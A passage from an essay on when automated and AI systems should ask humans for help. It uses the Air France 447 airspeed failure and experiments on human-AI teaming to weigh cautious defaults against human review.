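Willison prefers to limit what the agent can reach. An agent without the password to a customer database can't delete the database, even if a tired reviewer approves the deletion. But Anthropic notes that a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, needs upkeep because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network breaks the isolation.

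## Air France 447: a disagreement the crew could not settle

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Over the Atlantic that night, its airspeed measurements stopped agreeing. The two copilots had to take over within seconds, whereas a developer can usually leave a permission prompt unanswered for an hour without harm. The aircraft hit the sea early on 1 June, killing all 228 people on board.

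France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, worked out what happened from the flight recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed in 2011. The flight details below come from its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### How the aircraft compared its airspeeds

The A330 calculates its airspeed from two pressures. Three Pitot probes, which are small tubes that face into the airflow, measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure around the aircraft. Each probe supplies a separate speed calculation. The flight control computers then combine the three speeds as follows:

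1. Normally, use the median, which is the middle value.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If those two differ too much, reject them as well and switch to a control mode with fewer protections.
4. Switch to the same mode if the combined speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

The three probes work like an ensemble, although they are sensors, not models. Suppose they give speeds of 275, 273 and 272 knots, then ice blocks the third probe and it gives 100. The computers reject the 100 and use 274. But if ice blocks two probes and both give 100, the second rule rejects the only correct speed. The fourth rule catches this mistake if the readings drop suddenly.

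Voting protects well against one faulty probe, but all three probes fly through the same cloud, so ice can block them all at once. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them. Crystals that hit the outside bounce off, so no ice is visible there. The blockage usually clears after a minute or two.

The autopilot runs on separate computers, which need valid data from at least two of the three speed calculations. If they don't get it, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnect, and the crew has to fly by hand with less help than usual. The engines stay at their last thrust until a pilot changes it, and the bars that show pilots how to steer disappear from the displays.

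The control mode with fewer protections also lacks the normal safeguard against a stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The crew lost this safeguard just as they had to start flying by hand.

### From the disconnection to the crash

The captain had left the cockpit at about 2:02 am (all times are in UTC), after a short briefing between the two copilots. The less experienced copilot, in the right-hand seat, was the pilot flying. The aircraft was level at 35,000 feet with its nose about 2.5 degrees up.

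| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly twice. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 to 60 knots, and the standby display follows moments later |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:18–2:10:36 | He reads out warning messages in a disorganised way, then notices the climb and asks the pilot flying several times to descend |
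| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:50 | The other copilot starts calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning sounds continuously. The pilot flying selects maximum thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:37 | The other copilot takes the controls, and the pilot flying takes them back almost at once without saying so |
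| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid again and the stall warning restarts |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

The airspeeds disagreed for only about a minute. By the time they agreed again, the aircraft had climbed about 3,000 feet and lost about 90 knots, and the stall warning was already sounding. Knowing which probe had been right would no longer have been enough, because the crew now had to recognise a stall.

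The BEA lists several failures by the crew. They did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure for that situation. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb late, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. The crew did not identify the stall, so they did not take the actions that could have ended it.

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator. The one flying the plane had done so four months before the accident, and the other six months before. But the exercise had not been part of the courses that first qualified them on the Airbus A320, and their later A330 and A340 courses covered only the differences from types they already flew.

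The stall warning also became misleading. It uses only readings of the wing's angle that the computers accept as valid, and it stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, apparently because no valid reading was left. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the correct way to recover from a stall, valid readings returned and the warning restarted. A pilot who relied on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

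### A default that did not need the airspeed

Under the written procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a known pitch (the angle of the nose) and a known thrust. For an aircraft of a given weight at a given altitude, these two settings largely determine the speed. The pitch reading comes from inertial sensors, which don't depend on the Pitot probes. Pilots can therefore keep the aircraft safe for a while without finding out which airspeed reading is right.

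This is a cautious default that works whichever probe is correct. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic robot drives round a lake because that route is acceptable whether or not the ice holds.

The aircraft was close to such a state when the autopilot disconnected. It had been flying level with a steady pitch, and the engines stayed at their last thrust. Holding that pitch and thrust would probably have kept it near its earlier speed until the probes cleared. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds while making large movements to control the roll.

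The default failed because it depended on the crew to start it. They had to recognise the situation, remember the procedure and fly it accurately while warnings sounded and the controls responded differently from usual. A robot arm programmed to stop when uncertainty is high does so automatically.

A designer could reduce this dependence by displaying the procedure's pitch and thrust when the airspeeds disagree, or by having the autopilot hold them for a minute. The autopilot would need a reliable pitch reading but no airspeed. It would also need a way to detect when the procedure no longer fits, as was the case after 2:11:42, when the aircraft was in a stall and the crew needed to lower the nose.

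The BEA made 41 recommendations to French, European, American, Brazilian and Senegalese authorities and to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The recommendations on flying covered pilot training, the captain's relief, flight simulators, cockpit ergonomics and certification. Others covered flight recorders, air traffic control, search and rescue, feedback from earlier incidents and airline oversight. After the accident, Air France changed its maintenance, equipment and crew training. The European safety agency introduced certification measures and began work on new rules.

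### Do people struggle with the same cases as machines?

In the cost model from the introduction, asking a person makes sense only if they are unlikely to be wrong on the cases the system refers to them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) provides some evidence from two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

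For each of 1,440 answers, a team first agreed on a guess without help, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

A more detailed breakdown covers 682 cases in which the team revised its guess and had different answers to choose from, at least one of them correct. The two agents agreed in 55% of these cases, and all of those final answers were correct. They disagreed in the other 307 cases (45%), where the published figures imply that about 85% of the final answers were correct.

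The perfect record under agreement comes partly from how the researchers selected these cases. The breakdown leaves out cases where both agents gave the same wrong answer and the team had also been wrong, because no correct answer was available.

People and agents found some of the same questions hard. On 18% of the questions, both were right less than 40% of the time. People were better by more than 20 percentage points on only 11%. The question writers had tried to write questions on which each side's strengths would make up for the other's weaknesses, so the overlap may be larger in ordinary work.

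An earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found the same problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that showing people an AI's confidence changed which recommendations they accepted but did not improve their decisions, because the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for them.

A person who doesn't know the answer may also just repeat the system's. When Gor and colleagues' teams had no first guess, or were not confident in it, they adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. That is sensible when the agents are usually right. But if a system asks a person because two models disagree, and the person picks one of the models' answers without knowing more, asking adds little except delay.

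What would help depends on why the person can't answer. They may have too little time, no more information than the machine, or too little expertise, or the question may have no settled answer.

### Too little time

Asking the crew of flight 447 earlier would probably have gained only seconds. The computers could not have warned them before the first airspeed reading failed, because there was no disagreement to detect until then, and the standby display failed moments after the left one.

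A few minutes earlier, the crew had a better opportunity to agree on the pitch and thrust to hold if the airspeed readings failed. At 2:06 the pilot flying warned the cabin crew about turbulence ahead, and two minutes later the copilots changed course slightly, probably to avoid something on the weather radar. An aircraft could prompt crews to agree on these settings whenever ice crystals are likely, but most prompts would turn out to be unnecessary, which could cause alarm fatigue.

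The experiments with AI didn't vary how long people had before a decision became urgent. The evidence here for asking earlier therefore comes from the timing of this accident and from the robotaxi backlog, where answers also came too late.

A narrower question can also save time. "Which airspeed is right?" requires a diagnosis, while "Can you hold this pitch and thrust?" requires only an action. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested a similar way to narrow a choice. People had to name objects in photographs, identify the emotion in Reddit comments, or classify names in sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of help:

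- no help
- a list of the model's three most likely answers
- a conformal set like KnowNo's, with more options when the model is less confident

The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options. People who saw the conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks than people who always saw three options. This is good evidence that a well-chosen shortlist improves accuracy. It is weaker evidence that shortlists help with urgent decisions, because people weren't always faster with the lists than without help.

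The comparison also averages over easy and hard items, so it doesn't show whether people did worse when the model was unsure and the list was long. Those are the cases a system would refer to a person. A shortlist can do harm if it leaves out the right answer. For example, if all the probes were blocked, a list of their three airspeeds would not include the correct one.

### No more information than the machine

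If a person sees only what the machine has already used, more time won't help much. The remedy is to gather new evidence. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a human helper describes a piece to an AI worker, which picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it. The helper knows which piece is right but normally can't see which one the AI picked.

The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked how they would respond to the AI's last move. Only 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions:

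| What the participant saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 78% | 79% | 42 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 56 |
| The same, with doubt expressed only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 67 |
| The same, with doubt based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 54 |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 68 |

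The last column combines the study's acceptance rates with its share of correct moves. A decision counts as good if the person accepts a correct move or does not accept a wrong one. With only the usual message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description or a view of the board helped considerably, because it let them compare the AI's choice with the piece they had in mind.

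Expressions of doubt also helped when the researchers placed them only on wrong moves, which required knowing the right answers. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the moves marked as doubtful were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, this was hardly better than marking moves at random. People became much more suspicious of the correct moves that were marked, and overall decisions were slightly worse than with the description alone.

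A person who insisted on a further check of every move would have made 64 good decisions out of 100, better than three of the five versions and close to the best two. If a check takes little effort, always checking may therefore be safer than relying on a poorly informed person to spot mistakes. The participants judged recorded moves with nothing at stake, so people in a real collaboration might be more careful.

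The puzzle also shows why a system may not ask when a person could help. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the AI's uncertainty hardly changed because it became confident in the wrong piece. When shown the pieces as images, three models asked a clarifying question after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. A more specific instruction would often have made the right piece clear. With rewritten instructions, the error rate ranged from 0% for the most detailed wording to 77% for the vaguest.

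The crew of flight 447 had evidence independent of the Pitot probes, including the pitch, and the other copilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing. More instruments might not have helped them. They might have benefited from a display that showed the pitch, climb and loss of speed together, but only if they could take it in within seconds.

### Too little expertise

More information helps only if the person can interpret it. Gor and colleagues also recorded how the teams chose between the answers in the 307 cases where their agents disagreed. One of the researchers, who knew quiz tournaments well, determined this from recordings of the teams' discussions. The counts below are rounded from the published percentages.

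| How the team chose | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| An agent's stated confidence | 11 | 55% |
| Apparently at random | 22 | 50% |

Teams that used their own knowledge were right 91% of the time, compared with about 67% for all other methods combined. The difference may be partly because teams knew more about easier questions. Even so, it suggests sending a disagreement to somebody who knows the subject rather than to whoever is free. Confidence scores were a poor substitute for knowledge because different agents' scores weren't comparable.

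The teams also improved with practice at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. They could see how each agent performed during the matches, which reviewers can't do when mistakes are rare or slow to emerge.

Another response is to call a second person, who needs time to arrive and a record of what has happened. A copilot called the captain 45 seconds after the disconnection, and the captain arrived about 50 seconds later. By then the aircraft was deep in the stall, and the speed readings became invalid just as he came in. He had far more flying hours than either copilot, but he had missed the events that explained what he now saw.

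The second opinion also needs to be independent of the first. In a small sample of 31 quiz cases, a team's first guess was wrong, one agent agreed with it and the other had the right answer. The teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they were wrong and an agent could have helped. A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's answer could reinforce a mistake in the same way.

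The best evidence on second human opinions in these cases comes from breast screening, where arbitration removed many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled some correct recalls. The quiz tournaments didn't compare one person with two, so they can't show how much a second person adds.

### No settled answer

Even a better-informed person cannot settle some questions. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a Reddit comment expresses annoyance or amusement, and a third reader would only add another opinion. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment still had to choose one label, which the researchers scored against a single correct answer. A company that does the same with its reviewers will get an answer to every query, including those nobody can settle.

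Sometimes a narrower question has an answer when the original one doesn't. For example, the user can say which of two summaries they want to send, even if nobody can say which is better. If no narrower question has an answer, the system should accept "I don't know" and take the cautious default.

Asking can be worse than taking the default even when the question has an answer. In the introduction's example, a wrong action loses 1,000, a query loses 5 and the default loses 40. If a reviewer gets 10% of the flagged cases wrong, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 105, so the system should take the default.

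Now suppose the reviewer is only guessing in 15% of the cases and gets half of those wrong. These guesses account for 7.5 of the 10 percentage points. If the reviewer says "I don't know" instead of guessing, and the system then takes the default, the expected loss is:

*5 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.025 × 1000 = 36*

That is slightly better than always taking the default. The benefit depends on people recognising when they are guessing, which Gor and colleagues' teams often but not always did. When their first guess was wrong and an agent had the right answer, confident teams failed to adopt that answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams.

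None of the three experiments compared people who could say "I don't know" with people who had to answer. The formal results on abstaining support allowing that answer when the default is safe, and Anthropic's test of refusing dangerous commands shows that a default can work better than asking inattentive people. Neither shows how often reviewers would admit to not knowing, especially if their employer treats that as a failure.

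A system that admits it doesn't know also has to act on that admission. At 2:12:02, the pilot flying said he had no more displays, and the other copilot said they had no valid indications. They had told each other that they didn't know what the aircraft was doing, but the automation had already handed them control, so no cautious default followed.
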